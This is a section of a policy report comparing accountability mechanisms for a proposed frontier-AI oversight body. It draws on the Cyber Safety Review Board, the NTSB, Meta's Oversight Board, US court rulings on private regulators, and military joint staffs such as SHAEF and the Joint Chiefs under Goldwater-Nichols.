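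A committee can reduce the problem by publishing each member's vote and reasons. It can also assign every case to one named member, who presents the evidence and has to defend the decision afterwards.

The head of an integrated staff signs its orders, so everyone knows who decided. But several groups may claim to direct her. The board appoints her, the supervisor can overturn her decisions, and the developers lend her some of her best people. If the board wants quicker approvals and the supervisor wants more tests, she cannot satisfy both. She could also exploit the confusion by telling each that the other had insisted. A charter can prevent most of this by naming one body that may instruct or dismiss her and requiring that body to publish its instructions. Without such a charter, she may be blamed for a failure that the board caused by cutting her budget.

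Fear of blame affects decisions too. The head of an oversight body who would lose her job over a missed danger but not over a needless pause has a reason to pause too often. Similarly, when hospitals publish surgeons' death rates, surgeons can improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a review should judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. Reviewers would ask whether the head disclosed the evidence, stated what she didn't know and answered warnings in writing.

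Companies can hold the body to account much more easily than the public can. A developer that loses money because of a needless pause can sue, as MetLife did over its designation as systemically important. A hospital harmed by a model the body cleared would have a weaker case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Lower courts have also given self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA immunity from damages for their regulatory work. The body therefore has a reason not to intervene, because pausing a model carries more legal risk than clearing it.

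Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a body that supervises AI to record its decisions not to intervene and submit them for review. They point to FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had the kind of mixed membership that many people now want for AI. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started work in 2022 with 15 members. They included officials from the Pentagon, the FBI and the National Security Agency, and experts from companies such as Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. A Homeland Security official chaired the Board, and Heather Adkins, a Google executive, was deputy chair. The Board investigated major cyber incidents and made recommendations, but it couldn't punish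 anyone.

The Board also could not subpoena documents or witnesses, so it relied on companies to cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for a limited subpoena power in 2023 and didn't get it. Members with a conflict of interest had to recuse themselves. When the Board examined a break-in at Microsoft, for example, Adkins stepped aside because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had left CrowdStrike, the security firm he co-founded, replaced her as acting deputy chair. Recusal is easier to require in a field with hundreds of security firms than in one with a handful of frontier AI developers.

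The Microsoft review, published in April 2024, was the Board's toughest. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to the company's online email service. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had no direct evidence for its published explanation of how the hackers got the key, and it corrected the explanation in March 2024 after repeated questions from the Board.

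So a board without subpoena power could still get a powerful company to change its account, but it had less control over what it investigated. Biden's order had told the Board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies. The Board never reviewed that attack, and its first report was about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used open-source software. A full review of SolarWinds might well have embarrassed some of the agencies whose officials sat on the Board.

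On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. His memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Record reported that every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board lost their seat, but three people familiar with the matter told Nextgov that only the non-government members had (*DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move*, 2025).

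The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese-linked hackers who had penetrated at least nine telecommunications companies. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said that the review was still at an early stage and that the Board had needed a few years to work out how to run its investigations. Katie Moussouris, who had left the Board the previous spring, expected any successors to start from scratch. The department invited the dismissed members to reapply but appointed no new Board in the following months.

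Nobody had to explain what would happen to the Salt Typhoon review. The Board answered to the homeland security secretary, and the public had no formal way to hold the secretary accountable for ending its work. A former adviser to the department, writing in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), predicted that future committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. The prediction comes from a critic, but members have reason to be cautious after seeing their predecessors lose their seats in the middle of an inquiry.

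The department also closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) records. The advisory committee included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, elected officials and civil rights leaders. The department announced its members in April 2024 and gave notice in March 2025 that it was closing the board.

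A statute could give members of an investigative body fixed terms and require any secretary who halts a review to publish the reasons and the evidence collected so far. *Trump v. Slaughter* may not prevent this, because a board that only investigates and recommends has little of the executive power at issue in that case.

### Companies as parties to an investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, draws on companies' knowledge without giving them seats on its board. When an airliner crashes, the NTSB invites the airline, the manufacturers and usually the pilots' union to join the investigation as parties. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law. Each party sends technical staff and may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages.

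The parties' engineers work in groups on subjects such as engines or maintenance records, each under an NTSB investigator. They help examine the wreckage, explain how the aircraft should have behaved and check the group's factual notes. NTSB staff then write the analysis without them. Each party may submit its own view of the cause for the public file, but the agency's board members, who are presidential appointees, vote on the official cause.

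A party that breaks the rules can lose its place or its access. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash after the company published information about it without approval. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX, because Boeing had briefed reporters on the investigation. Boeing could not withhold its own records in response, because the NTSB can issue subpoenas.

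Companies have a strong motive to influence the fact-finding, because they usually face lawsuits after a crash. RAND researchers who studied the party system in 2000 worried about this conflict of interest and advised the NTSB to rely more on outside experts. Congress has weakened the motive a little by barring the use of NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages.

For AI incidents, this arrangement seems better than company seats on the investigating body. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have supplied its records and the engineers who could explain them, Hugging Face would have supplied its own evidence, and neither would have written the finding about the cause. Rival developers could have sent experts to the groups where their knowledge was useful. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, and a similar schedule would have given officials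 an early account. An AI investigator would have to secure a copy of the developer's logs at once, because they stay on the developer's own servers, whereas a crashed aircraft's recorders go straight to the NTSB.

The NTSB's members have less protection than its methods. President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Because the trust pays the members, Meta can't cut their pay after a ruling it dislikes, though it can decline to add money to the trust. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide cases.

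Meta must follow the Board's decisions on whether a post stays up, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations. In 2023, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

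*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026), written by two of the Board's members, recommends independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Yoshino and Lemos argue that such a body should have irrevocable funding and members from many regions, who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. The company should have to respond publicly to both the body's binding decisions and its advice. The body should judge the company by standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as a charter or international human rights law.

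Yoshino and Lemos apply this test to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that appoints a majority of the company's directors. They call the trust innovative but object that its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. Anthropic could answer these criticisms by publishing the agreement.

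By its own count, the Oversight Board has made more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and it says Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage counts a change in the wording of a notice the same as a change in what Meta allows. Critics have long complained that the Board reviews single posts while Meta's ranking algorithms and business model cause most of the harm. In 2020 some of them formed a rival group called the Real Facebook Oversight Board.

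The critics' best evidence comes from January 2025, when Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board complained in April that Meta had done this hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could still rule on posts under the new rules, but it had no say in the rules themselves. A board that could rule on a single AI model but not on the developer's safety policy would have the same problem. An AI board would also have less chance to correct a mistake, since Meta can restore a post but a developer can't retrieve model weights that the public has downloaded.

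| | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of companies | Their employees could be members | Supply facts as parties | Meta supplies information but has no seat |
| Can compel evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Binding decisions | None | None | On individual posts and accounts |
| Who can remove members | Homeland security secretary | President | Trustees, for misconduct |

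### Private enforcement of public rules

An AI oversight body with power over companies in the United States would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency. Courts are now deciding how closely the agency has to supervise it, in cases about the regulation of stockbrokers and horse racing.

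In 2020 Congress empowered a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission. At first the Commission could not question the Authority's policy choices, and it told people who objected to a horseshoe rule that it lacked the power to second-guess the rule. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down the arrangement in 2022, and Congress then let the Commission cancel, add to or modify the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making power have upheld it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

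They disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's powers to investigate, search, fine and sue because the Authority can use them without the Commission's approval. The Commission can review a fine later, but a penalty normally takes effect at once. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, an administrative judge agreed, and the Commission declined to review the decision. The court compared the system to letting private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police department reviewing the fines.

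The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the Authority "yields to FTC supervision", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the law stays in force across most of that circuit's territory. The Supreme Court may have to resolve the disagreement.

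FINRA has done better in court. In 2019 it accused Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A hearing panel ordered Alpine to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. FINRA later tried to expel the firm through a fast procedure, alleging that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, expulsion differs from a fine because the firm has to close its securities business, and a later victory can't reverse that.

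The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA intact but open to later challenges (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews expedited expulsions before they take effect. Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case on 23 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and found that she lacked jurisdiction over the eighth (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

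Howell relied heavily on the SEC's power to review FINRA's decisions and change its rules. In Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, called that review "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record that FINRA has compiled. His clients benefit from this argument, but it would apply more strongly to AI, where an agency reviewing an oversight body's decision may have no source of test results other than the body itself. Alpine's lawyers planned to appeal again.

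These rulings matter most for urgent orders. If a private body's duty officer orders a model stopped for 48 hours, the order may lapse before any agency reviews it. A developer could then argue that the body had used government power unsupervised, as the horse-racing authority had. The safest remedy is to have a public official sign each order, even if the private staff have done all the analysis. This would add about an hour if the official was on call.

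Thomas anticipates part of the problem by giving the supervisor its own power to enforce the rules. But FBT Gibbons notes that the Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA partly because the SEC can remove FINRA's directors, whereas under Thomas's plan only the board can remove its members. That rule protects members from the president, but it would also make it harder to argue that the organisation is subordinate to an agency.

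A broader challenge concerns how the directors are chosen. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States". *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that directors who issue binding federal rules are such officers even if their organisation is private. The Fifth Circuit rejected this view, and Howell reached the same result for FINRA. A racetrack company has asked the Supreme Court to decide the question, and Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the Court's docket, lists the petition as pending. If the company won, AI developers could probably no longer elect members of a board with binding powers.

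### Open meetings

A different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, generally applies to a body that only gives advice, if a federal agency set it up and it includes outsiders. The agency must file a charter, balance the group's membership, announce meetings in advance, and open the meetings and most of the papers to the public. It can close sessions that discuss classified information or trade secrets, which would probably include many of an AI committee's most interesting sessions.

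The Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, groups that mainly carry out operations, or private groups that no agency set up or manages. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force would probably not be covered because its members are all officials, and the companies' planned Standards Authority would not be covered because it is private. An integrated staff that issued orders would probably count as operational. The Act therefore requires the most openness from the bodies with the least power. The homeland security secretary can also exempt a committee, and did so for the Cyber Safety Review Board because it handled sensitive material.

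Exempting the Board's interviews made sense, since a company under attack is unlikely to describe its weaknesses at a public meeting. Exempting votes and membership would make less sense. Whatever its legal form, an AI body could be allowed to hear evidence in private but required to publish each member's interests, recusals and votes.

### When members are rivals

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade. If several developers sit on an oversight body and vote to delay a competitor's model, that competitor could claim that they colluded against it. Thomas's antitrust exception is meant to address this risk.

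Standards bodies have already faced the question of who answers for their decisions. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, sent 230 new members to the annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association. They wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt this campaign from antitrust law.

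In a second case, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. One of its vice-presidents was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about a feature of a rival's device. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply implying that the feature was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply against the rival. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. A joint body could likewise have to pay for what a secondee did in its name, so it needs strict recusal rules to protect itself as well.

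Government approval can reduce the legal risk. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the same provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Under an AI agreement, developers could write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could buy only from companies that followed them. This would be quicker than legislation, but it would depend on the continued interest of a president who has said he doesn't want to slow AI down.

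### A body that can only publish

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body that avoids most of these legal problems by having no power to give orders. It would ask each frontier developer, and the funds that invest in them, three questions:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
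- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must name a person, give a date and include a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a power to stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that the company has done neither. If an answer lacks any of these, the body publishes it as a "non-answer" under the company's name, with reasons. The company sees the judgement before publication, and the body publishes the company's reply unchanged beside it. A public register lists who has and has not answered.

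The body would have five to seven members with fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No developer or fund that the body judges would have a seat. Developers and investors would pay a levy into a common account. No contributor could supply more than 20 per cent, so the body would need at least five contributors. It would update its judgements every six months and dissolve if nobody took part within two years. One of its models is Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose judges publish opinions on bills but cannot block them.

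By Rosenbacke and colleagues' own definition, this arrangement produces answerability but not accountability, because a bad answer need not have consequences. They would leave the power to stop a training run or release to a separate supervisor inside each developer, first by contract and eventually by law. They also expect companies to publish plausible statements that nobody can check.

Another weakness is that the proposed body would read a company's answers without inspecting the company. It could pass a false answer that included a name, a date and a number, but would fail an honest, vague one. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The questions are still useful, and journalists or investors could ask them now, before the body exists.

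### Whether publicity changes conduct

The Microsoft review is the most encouraging case. In May 2024, a month after the review appeared, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. The review wasn't the only reason for this response. Microsoft had begun a security programme the previous November, and Russian hackers had since got into some of its executives' email. It also had to reassure the federal government, which buys a great deal of its software.

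The NTSB has no power to make rules either, but it reports that regulators and companies act on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. Costly recommendations can take much longer. Around 1970, it began urging railways to install systems that automatically stop a train before a collision. Congress required the systems in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and that law had more effect than nearly forty years of public advice. The railways finished installing them in 2020.

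Evidence from other fields is also mixed. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, David Dranove and colleagues found that doctors and hospitals chose healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. A developer that must publish test scores could similarly choose easier tests.

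Publicity seems to work best when someone who reads the finding can act on it. The government was a large customer of Microsoft, and the NTSB's recommendations go to regulators who can turn them into rules. The transport secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days. Meta's users had less leverage when the Oversight Board criticised the changes of January 2025, and most had no comparable network to move to.

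A frontier developer falls somewhere between these. Its business customers can switch to a rival, but they may stay if the criticised model is the best available. Its investors may care more about a delayed release than about a bad report. Congress could penalise developers for ignoring findings without giving the body any power to stop a model. For example, it could bar federal agencies from signing new contracts with a developer that had left a serious objection unanswered for 90 days. The Pentagon would probably ask for an exception. Any official who granted one should have to sign it and publish the reason or, if the reason is classified, disclose that one exists.

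## What military joint staffs show and where the comparison fails

Lawsuits, reviews and bad publicity come after a decision, whereas armed forces try to settle who is responsible beforehand by putting officers from rival services or allied countries on one staff under one commander. Historians and official inquiries have documented these staffs in detail, including their failures, so the staffs' record is a useful check on what people expect from an integrated staff for AI.

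### AI proposals with military features

No prominent AI proposal appears to call for a joint staff, a combined command or a supreme headquarters over the developers. The closest proposals borrow particular features of military organisation, for quite different reasons.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, the former head of CISA, proposes that the US government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the frontier developers would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including foreign ones. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers, with the evidence for and against them. The assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more government testing or convene an emergency response.

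Easterly points to the failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when agencies had many of the warning signs but nobody put them together in time. Because her plan needs no new law, a president could start it quickly, but it would give the official no new power to make a company stop a model. She doesn't mention independent members.

George Franco, a retired Special Forces officer and former strategist to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, borrows the military's rules for vetting people. In Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), he recommends background investigations, psychological screening and continuous monitoring for anyone who controls AI tools that could have catastrophic effects. For some tasks he would add a "double key", as for a nuclear launch, requiring two trusted people to approve a sensitive series of prompts. Franco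 worries mainly about criminals and hostile states getting hold of these tools. Vetting would do little to stop a company with trustworthy employees from releasing a model too early.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Philip Zelikow and colleagues, Hoover Institution, 2024) proposes a "coalition defense" in which the United States and its allies study the worst threats from AI and prepare countermeasures. Zelikow and colleagues were reluctant to move this work out of the civilian institutes that then led it, partly because civilian leadership may help keep allies' political support. Companies would do most of the work, since governments can't match their money, staff and knowledge. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make firms take part, but Zelikow and colleagues warn against relying on "blunt coercion".

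Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and the largest companies train frontier models together, because the cost may outgrow what any of them can afford alone. The proposal follows the example of the F-35 fighter project, which the United States leads and Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors carry out. Allies joined that project in three tiers according to how much they paid, and their tier affected how much technology they received and how soon they got aircraft.

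Belfield ranks such a project above a purely private or national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He also notes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending. His project would build AI as well as control it, so somebody else would have to oversee the project.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests checks for a project in which the US government develops artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks) under its own control. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model. Both technical staff and the leadership could trigger an emergency pause, whereas few armies would let junior staff halt an operation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is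 more tentative and lists the lessons of past military collaborations as a subject for research.

The Pentagon's new bodies mostly have purposes other than supervising AI companies. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that senators want a four-star general to lead a command for autonomous warfare. That command would use AI weapons. A steering committee in the defence bill for fiscal 2026 comes closer, because its task includes evaluating and governing advanced AI. DefenseScoop (2025) listed its members as the deputy defence secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy heads of the services and other senior officials. The list included no one from industry or an independent institution.

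### The Combined Chiefs of Staff and SHAEF

The best-known integrated military staff worked under a committee called the Combined Chiefs of Staff. The United States and Britain formed the committee after the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, and its members were the heads of both countries' armed services. The British chiefs stayed in London, so a mission led by Field Marshal Sir John Dill represented them at the regular meetings in Washington. Members didn't vote but argued until they agreed. If they couldn't agree, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had to settle the matter.

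In July 1942, the American chiefs wanted to cross the Channel as soon as possible, while the British thought an invasion of France that year would fail. Roosevelt overruled his own chiefs and chose landings in North Africa.

The Combined Chiefs set strategy and shared out scarce ships and aircraft, but they didn't run battles. In February 1944 they sent Dwight Eisenhower, the American general in charge of the coming invasion of France, a short directive to "enter the continent of Europe" and aim his operations at "the heart of Germany". His headquarters, SHAEF, had to work out how to do this.

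SHAEF paired British and American officers in its senior posts. Eisenhower's deputy was a British airman, Arthur Tedder. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, was American and had a British deputy. A British general, Kenneth Strong, ran the intelligence division with an American deputy, and an American, Harold Bull, ran operations with a British deputy. By early 1945 the headquarters had grown to about 16,000 people.

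SHAEF is poor evidence for choosing an integrated staff instead of a committee. It could act quickly because the committee above it had already settled what the two governments wanted. If an AI board had never decided how much risk to accept, the head of its staff would have to guess, and the board could disown her guess afterwards.

The Combined Chiefs also controlled some of what Eisenhower needed. Other commanders directed the heavy bombers and preferred to attack targets in Germany. Eisenhower wanted the bombers to wreck the French railways before the landings, and in March 1944 he wrote that he would ask to be relieved if the question wasn't settled at once. The Combined Chiefs gave him direction of the bombers in April and took it back in September. An AI staff would have a similar problem if its board kept control of the computing power the staff needed for tests.

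Each government kept a way of protecting its own troops. When the British general Kenneth Anderson joined Eisenhower's campaign in North Africa in 1942, his draft orders allowed him to appeal to London against an order that he thought endangered his army. Eisenhower objected, and the British limited the right to a "grave and exceptional situation" and required Anderson to tell Eisenhower first and give his reasons. This rule would suit secondees, such as an engineer on loan from a developer. She may sometimes need to consult her home organisation about an instruction, and having to tell the head first would let her do so openly.

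Eisenhower could not simply dismiss an ally's senior general either, and he depended on persuasion much more than his title of supreme commander suggests. In December 1944 he drafted a message that would have made the Combined Chiefs choose between him and Bernard Montgomery, the senior British field commander. Montgomery's chief of staff found out and got Montgomery to apologise. A few days later, Eisenhower ordered a withdrawal that would have given up Strasbourg. Charles de Gaulle told the French troops under Eisenhower's command to defend the city anyway, and Eisenhower changed the plan.

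### The Joint Chiefs before 1986

Congress gave the US Joint Chiefs of Staff a legal basis in 1947. The members are the heads of the services and, since 1949, a chairman. Until 1986 they were collectively the president's main military advisers, although each chief also had to run his own service and defend its budget.

The law didn't require the US Joint Chiefs of Staff to be unanimous, but they had good reasons to try. Agreement let each chief protect what his service cared about most, whereas if they split, the defence secretary chose between them and some services lost. They often traded support or signed papers too vague for any of them to object to. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that rivalry between the services kept the chiefs from giving President Johnson clear advice on Vietnam in 1964 and 1965.

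The Joint Staff, the officers who prepared the chiefs' papers, served all the chiefs together, so no single chief could tell it to finish a paper that another disliked. Drafts moved through stages named after the paper used for each (flimsy, buff and green), and the services could demand changes along the way. The officers who wrote the drafts stayed for a few years and then returned to their own services, which controlled their promotion. Those who had argued against their service's interests could expect their careers to suffer, so ambitious officers tried to avoid the Joint Staff.

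James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, later described the chiefs' advice as "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". In 1982 David Jones, then the chairman, publicly called for reform.

Two operations strengthened the reformers' case. In April 1980 an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran ended with eight deaths after a helicopter hit a transport aircraft in the desert. The units came from several services and had never rehearsed the whole mission together. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, Navy aircraft mistakenly attacked an Army command post and wounded 17 soldiers.

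### What the Goldwater-Nichols Act changed

Congress passed the Goldwater-Nichols Act in 1986, despite strong opposition from the Navy.

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Main military adviser | The chiefs as a group | The chairman |
| Joint Staff | Served all the chiefs | Works for the chairman |
| Disagreement | Chiefs negotiated until a paper suited everyone | Chairman gives his own advice and must pass on a chief's dissent |
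| Promotion | Joint service often harmed a career | Joint service normally necessary to become a general or admiral |

The chairman still doesn't command the forces. Orders go from the president through the defence secretary to the commander for a region or function, who controls the assigned units from every service. Congress also barred the Joint Staff from becoming a general staff over all the armed forces, because many members feared concentrating so much military power in one place.

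The promotion rules were probably the cleverest part. Congress made joint service a condition of reaching the top ranks. It also set a standard that officers on the Joint Staff, as a group, should be promoted at least as often as their peers at their own service's headquarters, and the Pentagon had to report the figures. A service could still punish one officer it considered disloyal, but it couldn't routinely hold officers back for doing joint duty without Congress noticing.

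### Whether the reform worked

Supporters of joint staffs usually cite the 1991 Gulf War. Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the American forces from every service, and a single air commander planned most of their daily bombing. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the president clear advice in his own name. Joint posts also became attractive to ambitious officers once promotion required them.

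The war is weaker evidence than it looks. By then the military had gone through a decade of higher spending and better training, and Iraq's army was badly outmatched. Congress changed the rules for every service at once, so there is no unreformed service for comparison. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor argued in *The Generals' War* (1995) that the services still partly fought separate campaigns, and that many of Iraq's best troops escaped because the Marines advanced faster than the Army's plan assumed.

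The career rules took a long time to work, even though the Pentagon can order people to move. In 2002, 16 years after the act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still relied on waivers to promote officers who hadn't done a joint tour.

Relying on one adviser also has a drawback. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the chairman, Richard Myers, supported the administration's plan. The Army's chief, Eric Shinseki, thought the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, and the public learned this because a senator asked him at a hearing. The deputy defence secretary dismissed the estimate two days later. Congress had protected a chief's right to disagree, but officials did not have to act on his advice.

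The Goldwater-Nichols Act probably improved how the US military services fight together, but there is much less evidence that it improved decisions about which wars to fight or how to end them. A joint AI oversight staff with similar rules might test models faster and more consistently but still apply a bad policy.

### Commissars and political advisers

An official inside a command has much more power if orders need her signature. In 1918 the Bolsheviks needed thousands of former tsarist officers for the Red Army but didn't trust them, so they paired commanders with political commissars. An order was invalid unless the commissar had signed it too.

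Soviet leaders repeatedly changed their minds about dual command. They moved towards a single commander in the 1920s, brought back dual command during Stalin's purges in 1937, and ended it in 1940 after the army performed poorly against Finland. They restored it in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, and abolished it again in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. From then on, a deputy who answered to the commander replaced the commissar. The party required the commissar's signature when it feared disloyalty, but dropped the requirement when it wanted faster and clearer decisions.

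The Red Army did much better after 1942, but it also had more weapons, more experienced officers and an overstretched enemy, so the end of dual command explains only part of the improvement. The party also kept control through political members on the councils that led the largest formations, and through secret police who watched officers of every rank.

Franco's double key is less troublesome than a commissar because both people follow the same rules and look for the same mistakes, whereas a commissar answered to a separate hierarchy and checked the commander's loyalty. Belfield describes a technical version of the double key for countries that don't trust each other. Chips would begin a frontier training run only after all the parties had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. That could work for a few planned training runs a year. Requiring every party's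 approval would be much riskier for an emergency shutdown, because one missing signature would leave the model running.

NATO puts political control above the commander. The North Atlantic Council, where every member country has to agree, approves an operation and sets its limits. Inside the headquarters, a political adviser, often a diplomat, warns the commander how governments and local people may react to a decision. The adviser can object and may have direct contact with a foreign ministry, but the commander can issue the order without the adviser's consent. Eisenhower worked with advisers of this kind in North Africa, including the American diplomat Robert Murphy and the future British prime minister Harold Macmillan.

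NATO's arrangement seems better for an AI staff. If the government has a veto, it should use it on the board or as the staff's supervisor, and officials inside the staff should have a right to be heard before the head decides. American law may still require a public official to sign binding orders. In that case, the official should be the head or her superior, not a second signatory who can't be blamed for delays.

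Countries also compete for the top job. An American has been NATO's supreme commander in Europe since 1950. *An American Should Be SACEUR* says that no formal document requires this and that the custom exists because the United States is the strongest member. JINSA, which published the paper, is an advocacy group that wants the custom to continue. On an AI staff, the largest developer might expect the same privilege. The charter should rule this out before anyone has a candidate.

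### Six conditions that armed forces can rely on

Joint staffs have some advantages that don't come from their formal structure. The table compares one country's armed services, wartime allies and competing AI developers.

| Condition | Services of one country | Wartime allies | AI developers | Could a US law create it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common superior | Yes | Only by agreement | No | Yes, within US jurisdiction |
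| Legal duty to obey | Yes | In part | Only where a law already applies | Yes, for defined orders |
| Shared enemy | In wartime | Yes | For some threats | No |
| Control of careers | Yes | Each country controls its own | Each company controls its own | In part |
| No right to leave | Yes | No | No | For companies, largely; for employees, no |
| No profit from delay | Mostly | Mostly | No | In part |

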